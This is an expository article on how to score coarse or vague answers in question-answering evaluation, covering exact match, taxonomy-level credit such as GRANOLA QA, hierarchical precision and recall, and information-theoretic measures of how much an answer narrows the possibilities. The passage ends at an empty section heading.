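# Scoring coarse answers: how to measure the information a vaguer answer conveys

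## What a coarse answer is and what a score of it must do

Many factual questions have several true answers that differ only in how exact they are. If a woman was born on 14 March 1962, then "14 March 1962", "March 1962", "1962", "the 1960s" and "the 20th century" are all true answers to "When was she born?" The level of detail of an answer is its grain, which here runs from fine (a day) to coarse (a century). A coarse answer leaves open several possibilities that a finer answer would rule out. For example, "March 1962" leaves open 31 days, and "1962" leaves open 365. Anyone who tests what a person or a language model knows has to decide how much credit such answers deserve, and the usual answer key doesn't show how much because it lists only one answer at one grain.

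People who evaluate question-answering software ran into this problem early. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, a paper from 2000, pointed out that Virginia, the United States and Earth are all correct answers to "Where was George Washington born?", though only Virginia is very useful. How specific an answer should be also depends on the question. "1799" suits "When did George Washington die?", while "When did George Washington live?" may need a coarser answer.

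Answers about things other than dates and places also vary in grain. *Granuscore* (2026), which proposes an automatic measure of granularity, defines it as the level of abstraction at which language represents entities or events. Someone asked who wrote *The Golden Gate* can reply "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist". *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) takes this example from an existing set of questions. Sometimes the difference in grain is only in the wording. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) compared a man who promises to come at "5:00 pm" with one who promises "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15, but the first man's lateness seems worse because he committed himself to a more precise time.

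### Why a coarser answer is safer and conveys less

The answer space is the set of possible exact answers, here every day on which the woman could have been born. An answer picks out the part of that set in which it would be true. The day lies inside the month, the month inside the year, the year inside the decade and the decade inside the century, so each coarser answer follows logically from the finer one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the consequence for probability the extension rule: if the set A includes the set B, then P(A) ≥ P(B). It holds whatever probabilities one starts from. "1962" can never be less probable than "14 March 1962". (People's stated probabilities often break the rule. In the same paper most subjects ranked a conjunction such as "bank teller and active feminist" above "bank teller" alone, so an evaluator who collects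 probabilities one grain at a time should check that they are in order.)

A coarse answer is safer but less informative, because a claim carries more information the less likely it is to be true. Philosophers call this the inverse range principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* traces to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap in 1952. "The 20th century" is nearly certain to be right for most people whose birthdays anyone asks about, so it tells the listener little.

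Accuracy is whether an answer is true at the grain at which the respondent gave it. Informativeness is how much the answer would narrow the answer space if it were true, by some stated measure. A false answer can therefore be highly informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a catered event that exactly 200 people will attend. "Between 100 and 200" is true and "201" is false, yet "201" is more informative. On Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, a contradiction carries the most information of all, so informativeness alone cannot serve as a score.

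Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, named the accuracy-informativeness trade-off and tested it on people's rankings of estimates. Their later paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), illustrates it with three forecasts of next year's inflation: "5%", "4–6%" and "2–20%". The last is the most likely to be correct, but it violates the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational norm that speakers should be suitably informative as well as truthful.

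### Two simple scores that fail

The table below shows the best answer at each grain for a respondent who is unsure of the woman's birthday, and the probability the respondent gives to that answer. The last two columns show the respondent's expected score under two common scoring rules. Exact match gives 1 point for the day in the answer key and 0 for anything else. Plain accuracy gives 1 point for any true answer and 0 for a false one.

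| Grain | Best answer | Probability | Expected exact match | Expected plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 14 March 1962 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Month | March 1962 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Year | 1962 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Decade | the 1960s | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Century | the 20th century | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

Exact match favours naming a day, even though the respondent thinks that day is 95% likely to be wrong. Over a hundred questions like this one, the respondent could give years, get about 65 right and score zero, or give days, get about 95 wrong and score about five. Plain accuracy always favours naming the century, even if the respondent is 98% sure of the day.

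The best answers in the table nest inside one another, so the example isolates the effect of grain. Best answers don't always nest. Someone may think 1963 is the most likely year but, because of one half-remembered date, think the most likely day is in 1962. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) describes a related difficulty, in which the best guess at an open question can conflict with the best guess at a yes-or-no question, even when an answer to one entails an answer to the other.

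Language models produce the exact-match failure in practice. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT for the birthday of Mark Bils and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. The true date is 1 December 1958. Every reply fails an exact match, although the model got the year right each time. Adding coarser answers to the key replaces this failure with another. The Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters in the Barbican Centre, in London. If the key omits "London", that answer counts as wrong, but if the key includes it, it earns as much as "The Barbican", though it is less specific.

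Current benchmarks mostly avoid scoring coarse answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, told its question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses a prompt that rewrites "When" as "In what month and year" and rejects questions that a small revision can't fix. This makes the required grain clear, but a respondent who knows only the year still gets no credit when the question asks for a date. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is just as strict with numerical answers, which must be correct to the last significant figure of the key.

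Other graders group vague answers with refusals. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) has a "not attempted" class for replies that decline to answer or are too vague to make a factual claim. But it also lists "incomplete" answers under "incorrect", so a judge could presumably put a bare "1962" in either class.

Plain accuracy can also rise just because answers become vaguer. Ellinger and Groh asked small language models for the birth and death dates of well-known people, then coarsened the answers. Reducing every date from one model, LFM2.5-1.2B, to its century raised its accuracy from 13.84% to 87.11%, though the model had learned nothing new. Ellinger and Groh's own score gives 100 for a correct day and less for coarser answers, and it deducts points for errors. On that score, coarsening raised the model's average from −73.52 to only 3.40, mainly by removing false detail.

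### Coarsening, abstaining and hedging

Instead of giving a coarser answer, a respondent that doubts the exact answer can abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", or keep the exact answer and put "probably" in front of it.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) places coarsening and abstention on one scale. A claim commits the speaker to a set of possible states of the world, and a less precise claim to a larger set. Abstention is the limiting case, in which the set contains every possible state. On this view, "I don't know" and "on Earth" leave a listener who wants a birthplace in the same position, but plain accuracy gives "on Earth" a full point and "I don't know" none.

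A hedging word leaves the claim unchanged. "Probably 14 March 1962" is still a claim about one day, and in the running example that claim still has a probability of 0.05. Coarsening to "1962" changes the claim and raises its probability to 0.65. Ellinger and Groh add that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves it unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. A numerical hedge is not much clearer, since, as Jiang and colleagues note, "an 80% chance" may describe the model's confidence rather than how often such answers are right. Hedges are still useful for showing how far to trust a claim, and a respondent can combine a hedge with a coarser answer by saying "probably 1962".

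Some words that look like hedges actually make an answer coarser. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) gives a grading example in which the true figure is about 120,000. The grader is to mark "100k" as incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted. Unlike "probably", "around" widens the range of values that would make the answer true. Under this rule, "more than 50k" gets the same score as no answer, even though it is true and rules out many values.

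### Three choices behind every score

A score that avoids both failures must specify the answer space and its prior, the measure of informativeness, and the rule that combines informativeness with accuracy. The prior is the probability assigned to each possible answer before anyone has answered. It is separate from the probabilities in the table above, which describe the respondent's beliefs.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) make all three choices explicit in *Good Guesses*, a philosophical account of how people guess. In their example, Latif has offers from four law schools. Past students with the same offers went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. The answer space is the four schools, and a guess's informativeness is the share of them it rules out. "Yale" rules out three quarters, "Yale or Harvard" rules out half, and "Somewhere" rules out none, so it is sure to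 be true but unhelpful. The combining rule gives a false guess a value of zero and a true guess a value that increases with its informativeness. The philosopher Isaac Levi had measured informativeness in much the same way in 1967.

Each of these choices has alternatives. Counting the schools ruled out makes "NYU" as informative as "Yale", whereas the inverse range principle makes "NYU" more informative because it was less expected. Ellinger and Groh start from a thousand-year window in which every day is equally likely, measure informativeness on a logarithmic scale, and apply a fixed penalty for a wrong answer.

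The prior can affect a score as much as the formula does. "The 20th century" rules out nine tenths of the possibilities if they span a thousand years, but almost none if the question is about a film star whom everyone knows to be alive and middle-aged. The measure also has to rank answers when neither implies the other, such as "in 1962" and "in the month of March", which are both coarser than the full date.

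### Tests for a score

There are many possible combinations, so an evaluator needs grounds for rejecting some. Philosophers already test rules for guessing against constraints. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper objects that Dorst and Mandelkern's rule violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and offers another rule that satisfies them. Five tests cover most of the ways a score of coarse answers can go wrong.

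1. A vacuous answer earns nothing. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if one could produce it from the question with the name blanked out, as "Earth" answers "Where was [X] born?". Such an answer should earn no more than "I don't know". Plain accuracy fails here. So does Dorst and Mandelkern's rule as it stands, because it grants every true answer some minimum value, though they meant it to explain guesses and not to grade them.

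2. A finer true answer never earns less than a coarser true one. This is a weak demand, and both exact match and plain accuracy meet it.

3. Redrawing the categories does not change the ranking of answers or respondents. For one question about a place of death, the language model that Yona and colleagues used to write coarser answers put the region Île-de-France between Paris and France. "France" conveys the same information with or without that extra step, so its standing against other answers should not depend on whether somebody thought of the region.

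4. The score rewards reporting what one believes. Exact match fails badly, since it pays the respondent in the table to name a day it does not believe. A comment under *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the corresponding trouble with ranges: a reward for accuracy alone leads people to widen them, and nobody has an obvious answer to how large the reward for narrowness should be.

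5. The score agrees with users. Yaniv and Foster found that people will sometimes prefer a narrow estimate that just misses to a wide one that contains the truth, which no score that gives zero to every false answer can reproduce. Agreement with users can also pull against the demand that finer true answers never earn less, because, according to *Granuscore*, earlier work on dialogue systems found that replies can lower user satisfaction by being too fine as well as too coarse.

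## Counting levels in a taxonomy

The simplest way to give a coarse answer partial credit is to score it by its place in a list. The evaluator lists the true answers from fine to coarse, finds the finest one that the response matches, and gives the credit set for that level. In the running example, the list has five entries, from "14 March 1962" to "the 20th century". A response of "1962" matches the third entry, and "1963" matches none.

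In 2024, Yona and colleagues used this procedure to build GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels"), a test of language models. Each response gets two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the response matches any entry in the list and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the position of the finest matching entry, and 0 if there is no match. The finest answer scores 1, and each further step down the list multiplies the score by exp(−λ), which is about 0.78 when λ = 0.25. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0 for informativeness, so errors carry no penalty.

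λ sets how steeply the credit falls, and nothing in the procedure fixes its value. In the running example it decides which answer pays best. Multiply each level's credit by the respondent's probability of being right, and the century has the highest expected informativeness when λ is below about 0.10. The decade comes first from there to 0.33, the year from 0.33 to 1.28, and the day above that. The month never comes first, because it beats the day only when λ is below 1.10 and beats the year only when λ is above 1.47.

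### Building the list of answers

Writing such lists by hand for thousands of questions would be slow, so Yona and colleagues automated the process. They started from EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from facts in Wikidata, a free structured database, using templates such as "Where was [X] born?" They dropped question types whose answers were already coarse, such as those asking for a continent, and questions with more than one correct answer. For the rest, they looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the people and things in the question and answer. For example, Michael Madhusudan Dutta, who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English, is described as "Bengali poet and dramatist". They used these descriptions instead of full database records because the records also hold properties that nobody wants in an answer (their example is the translator's shoe size).

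PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model at the time, received the question, the answer and the descriptions, with instructions to give answers from finest to coarsest and stop before they became trivial.

About 30% of the names matched several Wikidata entries. "Berlin", for example, is the German capital but also a place in Ohio, Massachusetts and Maryland. Yona and colleagues took the entry with the lowest identification number, and when that was the wrong one, its description usually clashed with the question. For "Who is the author of *Hollywood*?", the chosen entry described a neighbourhood in Los Angeles. They used a language model to flag such clashes and removed 1,409 questions as a result.

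The finished dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions of 16 types, with an average of 2.9 answers per question. None of the types has dates as answers, although the paper's opening example is about birthdays.

Yona and colleagues then checked 124 questions and their 358 answers by hand and found that every answer was true. But 6% of cases had a vacuous answer, such as "a music label" for "What music label is Sarah Buxton represented by?" That answer is second in its list, so at λ = 0.25 it earns 0.78 of full credit, though giving it takes no knowledge. Another 9% had answers out of order. For the owner of the Eccles Coliseum stadium, the list is "Southern Utah University", "a public university", "a public university in Utah". If responses have to match exactly, adding "in Utah" to "a public university" lowers the score.

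Ellinger and Groh later cleaned the data further, using a procedure from the earlier paper on *Granuscore*, and worked with 10,038 questions. Granuscore's automatic measure reliably recovers the dataset's fine-to-coarse orderings, so most of the lists seem to be in the right order.

### Results with coarse credit

The main experiment scored the same responses twice, once against only the finest answer and once against the whole list. With ordinary decoding, in which the model writes its most likely answer, using the whole list raised accuracy by only about 5 points. The gain was small because the models seldom gave coarse answers, so it doesn't show that they lacked coarser knowledge.

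The gain came close to 20 points when the models combined several attempts. In this method, which Yona and colleagues call Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a model answers the question several times with some randomness. A second prompt is then used to produce the most specific answer consistent with all the attempts, or "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common. For example, if the attempts are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, the final answer is "Germany", whereas a majority vote would give "Hamburg".

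With ordinary decoding, the medium-sized model, PaLM 2-M, answered half the questions wrong. Asking it to say "IDK" when unsure and using DRAG both cut the errors to between 35% and 37%. With the IDK instruction, the model did so by declining about 20% of the questions, while with DRAG it declined 7% and gave true coarse answers to about 20%. Informativeness separates the two methods because it gives some credit for coarse answers and none for refusals, whereas plain accuracy over the attempted questions would barely distinguish them.

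The gain was largest for obscure subjects. As subjects' Wikipedia page views fell, accuracy on exact answers dropped steeply, but accuracy on the whole list levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models contain coarse information even about very rare people and places. They acknowledge that some of the correct coarse answers may be guesses. A respondent who says "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name will often be right, whereas guessing the city is much harder. Scoring by level gives a correct guess the same credit as an answer based on knowledge.

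The list is still needed, because measuring how close each response is in meaning to the exact answer barely separates true coarse answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues tried this with BLEURT, a trained model that rates the similarity of two texts. Responses that matched the exact answer averaged 0.83, those that were true only at a coarser level averaged 0.28, and wrong ones averaged 0.26. "London", as the location of Battersea Park, scored 0.06 against the reference "Battersea".

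### Deciding what counts as a match

GRANOLA QA compares wording and counts a response as matching an entry if their F1 score exceeds a threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that appear in the entry and the share of the entry's words that appear in the response. A low threshold lets a coarse answer match a finer entry. "London" has an F1 of 0.40 with "London Borough of Sutton", an entry for the place where Tilly Armstrong died, and 0.50 with "City of London", an entry for the Guildhall School.

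Word overlap would work worse for dates. "15 March 1962" shares two of its three words with "14 March 1962", which gives an F1 of 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.6 the wrong day would earn full credit. The true answer "1962" also has an F1 of 0.67 with "March 1962", so it would be counted as "March 1962" and earn 0.78 at λ = 0.25. Ellinger and Groh avoid this with a rule-based parser that turns "14 March 1879" into a date and works out the month, season, year, decade and century that contain it. They checked 25 of its readings by hand and found no mistakes. Places need more work, because the word "Munich" doesn't show that the city is in Bavaria.

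Even with perfect parsing, the evaluator has to decide how to score an answer finer than the reference. Wikidata gives only a year or a century for many historical figures. Suppose the reference is "1962" and the response is "14 March 1962". Valmadre (2022), in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points*, a study of image classifiers, cuts such a prediction back to the reference and gives it full credit, so an invented day goes unpenalized. Ellinger and Groh mark it wrong because they cannot verify the extra detail, which means that a correct day missing from Wikidata counts as an error. Since language models tend to supply more detail than they know, the stricter rule seems safer for them, though dropping questions with coarse references would avoid the choice.

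Answers of the form "either A or B" are hard to place in any list. Ellinger and Groh's parser treats conflicting alternatives as impossible to evaluate. If a person died in York, the answer "possibly York or Bath" still counts as an attempt and gets the same score as a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh list this as a limitation.

The alternative is to move up to the smallest category that contains both possibilities, but this treats equally narrow answers inconsistently. "1961 or 1962" becomes "the 1960s", but "1959 or 1960" becomes "the 20th century" because no decade contains both years. Hierarchies have this problem because they allow only certain sets of possibilities as answers. Deng, Krause and colleagues note in *Hedging Your Bets*, a 2012 paper on image recognition, that their classifier can choose only categories in the hierarchy, while other classifiers can output any set of classes.

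An answer on a different branch of the hierarchy is false but may be partly right. "15 March 1962" has the wrong day in the right month, and GRANOLA QA gives it no credit if the matching is strict. A response can also contradict itself, as when someone is said to come from North Rhine-Westphalia, "more precisely" from Munich, which is in Bavaria. Ellinger and Groh reduce this response to "Germany" when they prepare training material, but give the original no positive credit when they score answers.

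### Partial credit through shared ancestors

Some evaluators want to give near misses partial credit. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, use two existing measures for this, hierarchical precision and hierarchical recall. Both need a taxonomy, a tree that starts from one all-inclusive category (the root) and divides into narrower ones. A category's ancestors are all the categories on the path from the root down to it, including the root and the category itself. Hierarchical precision is the number of ancestors that the response and the reference share, divided by the number of ancestors of the response. Hierarchical recall is the same shared count divided by the number of ancestors of the reference.

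Precision falls when the response contains incorrect detail, and recall falls when it leaves out correct detail. For a picture of a train, "a mode of transport" has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75. For a picture of Stirling Castle, the name of a French castle, the Château de Ranrouët, has a precision and recall of 0.83.

The running example has six categories on its path: the root ("some date"), the century, the decade, the year, the month and the day. The last column of the table gives the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

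| Response | True? | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1962 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 March 1962 | no | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1962 | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1963 | no | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| some date | yes | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Two of these results should worry an evaluator. The vacuous answer gets perfect precision and some recall, because every answer shares the root, and the false "15 March 1962" gets a higher combined score than the true "1962". That ranking might be reasonable for someone who only wants to be close to the right date, but it is a poor way to discourage a model from making up days.

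Reporting precision and recall together can reveal patterns that a single accuracy figure would hide. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues asked eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text, "What species is this?" about 6,000 photographs of plants and animals. LLaVA came last on exact match but had high precision and low recall, so its answers were often vague but seldom on the wrong branch of the taxonomy. GPT-4 came first on exact match and recall, but QVLChat beat it on precision because more of GPT-4's specific answers were wrong. These models are now old, so the comparison is more useful for its method than for its ranking.

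The method also depends on putting free text in the right place in the tree. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues placed 416 model outputs by hand and tested several automatic methods against those placements. The most accurate method was exactly right for 47% of the outputs. Its errors were often close to the right category, but they affect every score computed afterwards. General text-similarity scores were no substitute for hierarchical precision. On 100,000 pairs of labels from each of two taxonomies, none of the nine tested had a rank correlation with it above 0.35.

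### The effect of adding a level

Both kinds of score count steps, and the number of steps depends on who drew up the levels. Suppose the evaluator adds "the early 1960s", meaning 1960 to 1964, between the year and the decade. This level is realistic, since Ellinger and Groh's parser already recognises "early", "mid" and "late". The table shows expected informativeness at λ = 0.25 before and after the change.

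| Answer | Probability | Credit with five levels | Expected score | Credit with six levels | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1962 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| March 1962 | 0.15 | 0.779 | 0.117 | 0.779 | 0.117 |
| 1962 | 0.65 | 0.607 | 0.394 | 0.607 | 0.394 |
| the 1960s | 0.90 | 0.472 | 0.425 | 0.368 | 0.331 |
| the 20th century | 0.99 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.287 | 0.284 |

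With five levels, the decade scores 0.425 and the year 0.394. Adding a sixth level lowers the decade's score to 0.331, below the year's, even though the answers and the respondent's confidence in them are unchanged. "The early 1960s" now earns 0.472 when true, so it would beat the year only if the respondent gave it a probability above 0.83. Hierarchical recall also changes, falling from 0.50 to 0.43 for "the 1960s" and rising from 0.67 to 0.71 for "1962".

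The same thing happens across the questions in GRANOLA-EQ, because the language model set the number of levels for each one. About 20% of questions have two answers, 60% have three and 15% have four or more. "France" earns 0.61 when the list includes Île-de-France between Paris and France, but would earn 0.78 without the region. "Essex", for the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, and "an economist", for the child of August von Hayek, earn the same credit because both are second in their lists, though one narrows the answer to an English county and the other to a profession.

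Hand-built taxonomies have this problem too. When Wikidata offered several paths from the root to a category, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues kept the longest and broke ties at random, so an answer's ancestors depended partly on chance. They warn that even the expert-made species taxonomy divides some branches more finely than others, and suggest that experts could assign a length to each link.

### Weighting a level by what it covers

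Resnik's *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1995) points out that links in real taxonomies cover very unequal distances. In WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns under broader ones, a single link joins "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", and another joins "phytoplankton" to "living thing". Resnik proposed ignoring the links and giving each concept c a weight of −log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of encountering an instance of c. This requires no expert judgement about link lengths. He estimated the probabilities from a million words of American English, counting each "dime" towards dime, coin and every broader concept above them. The root covers everything, so its probability is 1 and its weight is 0.

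Resnik tested the weights on word similarity, measuring how similar two words are by the information content of the most informative concept that covers both. On 28 pairs of nouns, his measure correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings, against 0.66 for counting links. An individual person's ratings correlated at about 0.90 with the same benchmark. Most of the improvement over counting links came from the logarithm, since a version using plain probabilities reached only 0.67. But the test was small, and a rival measure that took the logarithm of path length did better on these pairs and worse on a larger set. The test also measured word similarity, so it only indirectly supports using such weights to score answers.

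Deng and colleagues applied the idea to coarse answers. Their classifier could label a picture "kangaroo", "mammal" or "animal", depending on its confidence. The finest categories in the hierarchy are called leaves. A true label scored log₂ of the total number of leaves minus log₂ of the number under that label, and a false label scored zero. With four leaves (dog, bird, car and boat), a true label of "dog" scores 2, "animal" scores 1 and "entity" scores 0.

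This removes the effect of adding a level. If the leaves are days, "the 1960s" covers 3,653 leaves whether or not the taxonomy includes "the early 1960s", so its weight stays the same. The new level only splits one step into two. Going from the decade to its first half divides the possibilities by two, and going from there to a year divides them by five. Together these steps divide the possibilities by ten, as the single step did. Because the weights are logarithms, the gains add up to the same total (1 + 2.32 = 3.32 bits). An answer's depth in the tree now affects its score only through the number of possibilities the answer rules out.

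Counting levels is therefore a special case. As Valmadre notes, the two measures are proportional in a regular tree, where every category divides into the same number of parts. The calendar is close to regular, since a century has ten decades, a decade ten years, a year twelve months and a month about thirty days. The list "Friedrich Hayek", "an economist" is far from regular, because its only step goes from one man to a whole profession.

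Deng and colleagues also showed that a classifier can use these weights to convey more information. A classifier that always named one of the 57 finest categories was right 39.1% of the time, so it conveyed 39.1% of the maximum possible information. A classifier that chose the label with the highest expected reward was right 58.3% of the time and conveyed 41.2%. The gain in information was small, but the number of errors fell by nearly a third.

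The weights can also replace step counts in precision and recall. Valmadre takes the information in the finest category that the response and reference share, then divides it by the information in the response to get precision and by the information in the reference to get recall. A response of "some date" then has a recall of zero, as it should. But the near miss still scores higher than the true, vaguer answer. If the tree covers the days of a thousand years, the false "15 March 1962" scores 0.73 on both measures, while the true "1962" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.54, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.70. An evaluator who thinks false answers should score zero needs Deng and colleagues' rule instead.

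The set of leaves still depends on people's decisions. If biologists split one species into three, every category above it gains two leaves, so its weight changes although the animals are the same. Ellinger and Groh score places by counting the 1,092 cities in their dataset and averaging the counts at each level. All countries therefore earn the same credit, even one with a single city, where naming the country identifies the city. There is no ready-made count for "an economist" as an answer to who August von Hayek's child was, so the evaluator has to decide who else the child could have been before weighting that answer.

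## Measuring how far an answer narrows the possibilities

The logarithmic weights that Deng and colleagues gave to categories also work without a taxonomy. If a question has N equally likely exact answers and a coarse answer leaves n of them open, the coarse answer conveys log(N/n). Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. The mathematics magazine *Plus* dates the idea of measuring a statement by the possibilities it excludes to the 1920s. Its example is "It's Monday", which rules out six of the seven days and so conveys log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

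When some exact answers are more likely than others, the measure must use their probabilities rather than a count. The general formula is −log P(A), where A is the set of exact answers that would make the coarse answer true and P(A) is the prior probability of that set. When all N exact answers are equally likely, P(A) is n/N and the formula gives the same result as counting. An answer that is certain beforehand to be true has P(A) = 1 and scores zero. By the extension rule, a finer answer never conveys less information than a coarser one that it implies.

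The formula needs only a set and its probability, so it can score answers that do not fit into a tree. If every date in a thousand-year span is equally likely, "1961 or 1962" and "1959 or 1960" each convey 8.97 bits because each leaves two years open, although only the first pair falls within one decade. The formula can also compare "in 1962" (9.97 bits) with "in the month of March" (3.58 bits), even though neither implies the other.

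### Two ways to count what an answer rules out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, compared −log P(A) with a simpler measure, 1 − P(A). Bar-Hillel and Carnap (1953) presented the theory in a philosophy of science journal, in *Semantic Information*. Their example is a census that records only whether each of three people is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 possible results. "Person A is male" rules out 32 of them, so it scores 1/2 on the simpler measure and 1 bit on the logarithmic one. "Person A is a young man and person B is a young woman" leaves four results open, so it scores 0.94 and 4 bits.

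Both measures rise as P(A) falls, so they put answers in the same order. But they space them differently, which matters when a score combines informativeness with the risk of being wrong. The table applies both measures to the running example, with a prior spanning 1,000 years. The last two columns multiply each value by the respondent's probability of being right, since a false answer scores zero.

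| Answer | Respondent's probability | 1 − P(A) | −log₂ P(A), in bits | Expected 1 − P(A) | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1962 | 0.05 | 0.999997 | 18.48 | 0.050 | 0.92 |
| March 1962 | 0.15 | 0.99992 | 13.55 | 0.150 | 2.03 |
| 1962 | 0.65 | 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.649 | 6.48 |
| the 1960s | 0.90 | 0.99 | 6.64 | 0.891 | 5.98 |
| the 20th century | 0.99 | 0.9 | 3.32 | 0.891 | 3.29 |

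On the simpler measure, even "the 20th century" gets nine tenths of the maximum, and the decade and the century tie for the best expected score. This makes the measure close to plain accuracy. The logarithmic measure favours the year. It adds 3.32 bits for each step from century to decade to year, because each step divides the possibilities by ten.

Dorst and Mandelkern score an answer A as 1 − P(A), treating all possibilities as equally probable. This works for their example with four law schools, but with 365,000 possible days, almost every answer anyone would give scores close to 1.

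Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted a second measure for a different reason: the simpler measure gives a fact a lower score when it is learned after other, unrelated facts. If someone learns three unrelated facts, each as likely to be false as true, the simpler measure scores them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, while the logarithmic measure gives each fact 1 bit. Similarly, the 9.97 bits of "in 1962" and the 3.58 bits of "in the month of March" add up to the 13.55 bits of "March 1962".

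With the logarithmic measure, two statements can, counterintuitively, convey more together than the sum of what each conveys alone. In an example from the 1952 report, two statements each leave 32 of 64 possibilities open, and only one possibility is in both sets. Each statement conveys 1 bit, but together they identify the answer and convey 6 bits. This can't happen with 1 − P(A). Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have at least two notions of how much a statement says, and that no one measure can satisfy every intuition about them. The choice seems easier for coarse answers, because the answer spaces are usually large, and 1 − P(A) is then of little use since it barely separates a century from a day.

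A true calculation such as "17 × 19 = 323" conveys no information on either measure, because the theory assumes an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. An evaluator who wants to give partial credit for "between 300 and 400" therefore needs a prior that describes someone who hasn't done the multiplication.

### Surprise, change in entropy and change in belief

People often describe an informative answer as one that "reduces entropy". Entropy measures how uncertain someone is. For probabilities p(x) over the exact answers x, it is

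H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

which is the average number of bits that learning the exact answer would convey. Ten equally likely years have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and a year that the listener already knows has an entropy of 0. But the phrase "entropy reduction" can refer to any of three quantities. If p stands for the listener's beliefs before the answer and q for the beliefs afterwards, they are:

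- the surprise of the answer, −log P(A)
- the change in entropy, H(p) − H(q)
- the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), also known as relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The surprise and the divergence are equal whenever the listener simply takes the answer as true. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, proved this for readers, who revise their beliefs about the structure of a sentence with each new word. The proof carries over directly to answers. A listener who takes A as true gives every x outside A a probability of zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. For every x in A, then,

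q(x) = p(x)/P(A), and so q(x)/p(x) = 1/P(A).

This ratio is the same for every x that survives, which means that it comes out of the sum:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(1/P(A)) = log(1/P(A)) × Σ q(x) = −log P(A).

The last step holds because the new probabilities sum to 1. The proof works even if the exact answers are not equally likely.

The information an answer conveys is different from the change in the listener's entropy. Levy separates two theories of reading difficulty, one based on a word's surprise and the other on the change in the reader's uncertainty, and notes that the two quantities need not be related. An answer can even convey information while making the listener less certain. Suppose a listener knows that the woman was born in the 1960s, gives 1962 a probability of 0.9, and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining nine years. The entropy is 0.79 bits. If someone who knows the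 date says "not 1962", nine equally likely years remain and the entropy rises to 3.17 bits. The answer still conveys −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits, because it corrects a confident mistake.

| Answer | Prior probability | Surprise and divergence (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1962" | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| "not 1962" | 0.1 | 3.32 | −2.38 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.47 | 0.47 |

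A score based on the fall in entropy would reward the answer that confirms what the listener already thought and rank the true correction below "I don't know". It is therefore a poor way to grade single answers, though it does describe how certain the listener is afterwards.

The averages in the last row agree because the average fall in entropy always equals the average divergence when a listener updates correctly and each possible reply is weighted by its probability. Both averages equal the mutual information between the reply and the exact answer. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) explains that this quantity is never negative and how that fits with individual losses. The choice between the two measures therefore affects the score of each answer but not a long-run average of this kind.

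Average surprise also equals mutual information, but only if the exact answer determines which reply the listener hears, as it does in the table. If a respondent sometimes says "1962" and sometimes "the 1960s" for the same woman, that variation adds to the average surprise but gives the listener no information about her birthday.

With a uniform prior, the three quantities are equal for every answer taken as true. The entropy is log N before the answer and log n after it, so it falls by log(N/n). Most textbook examples use equal probabilities, which may be why the phrase "entropy reduction" causes so little trouble there.

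#### Answers that the listener cannot simply take as true

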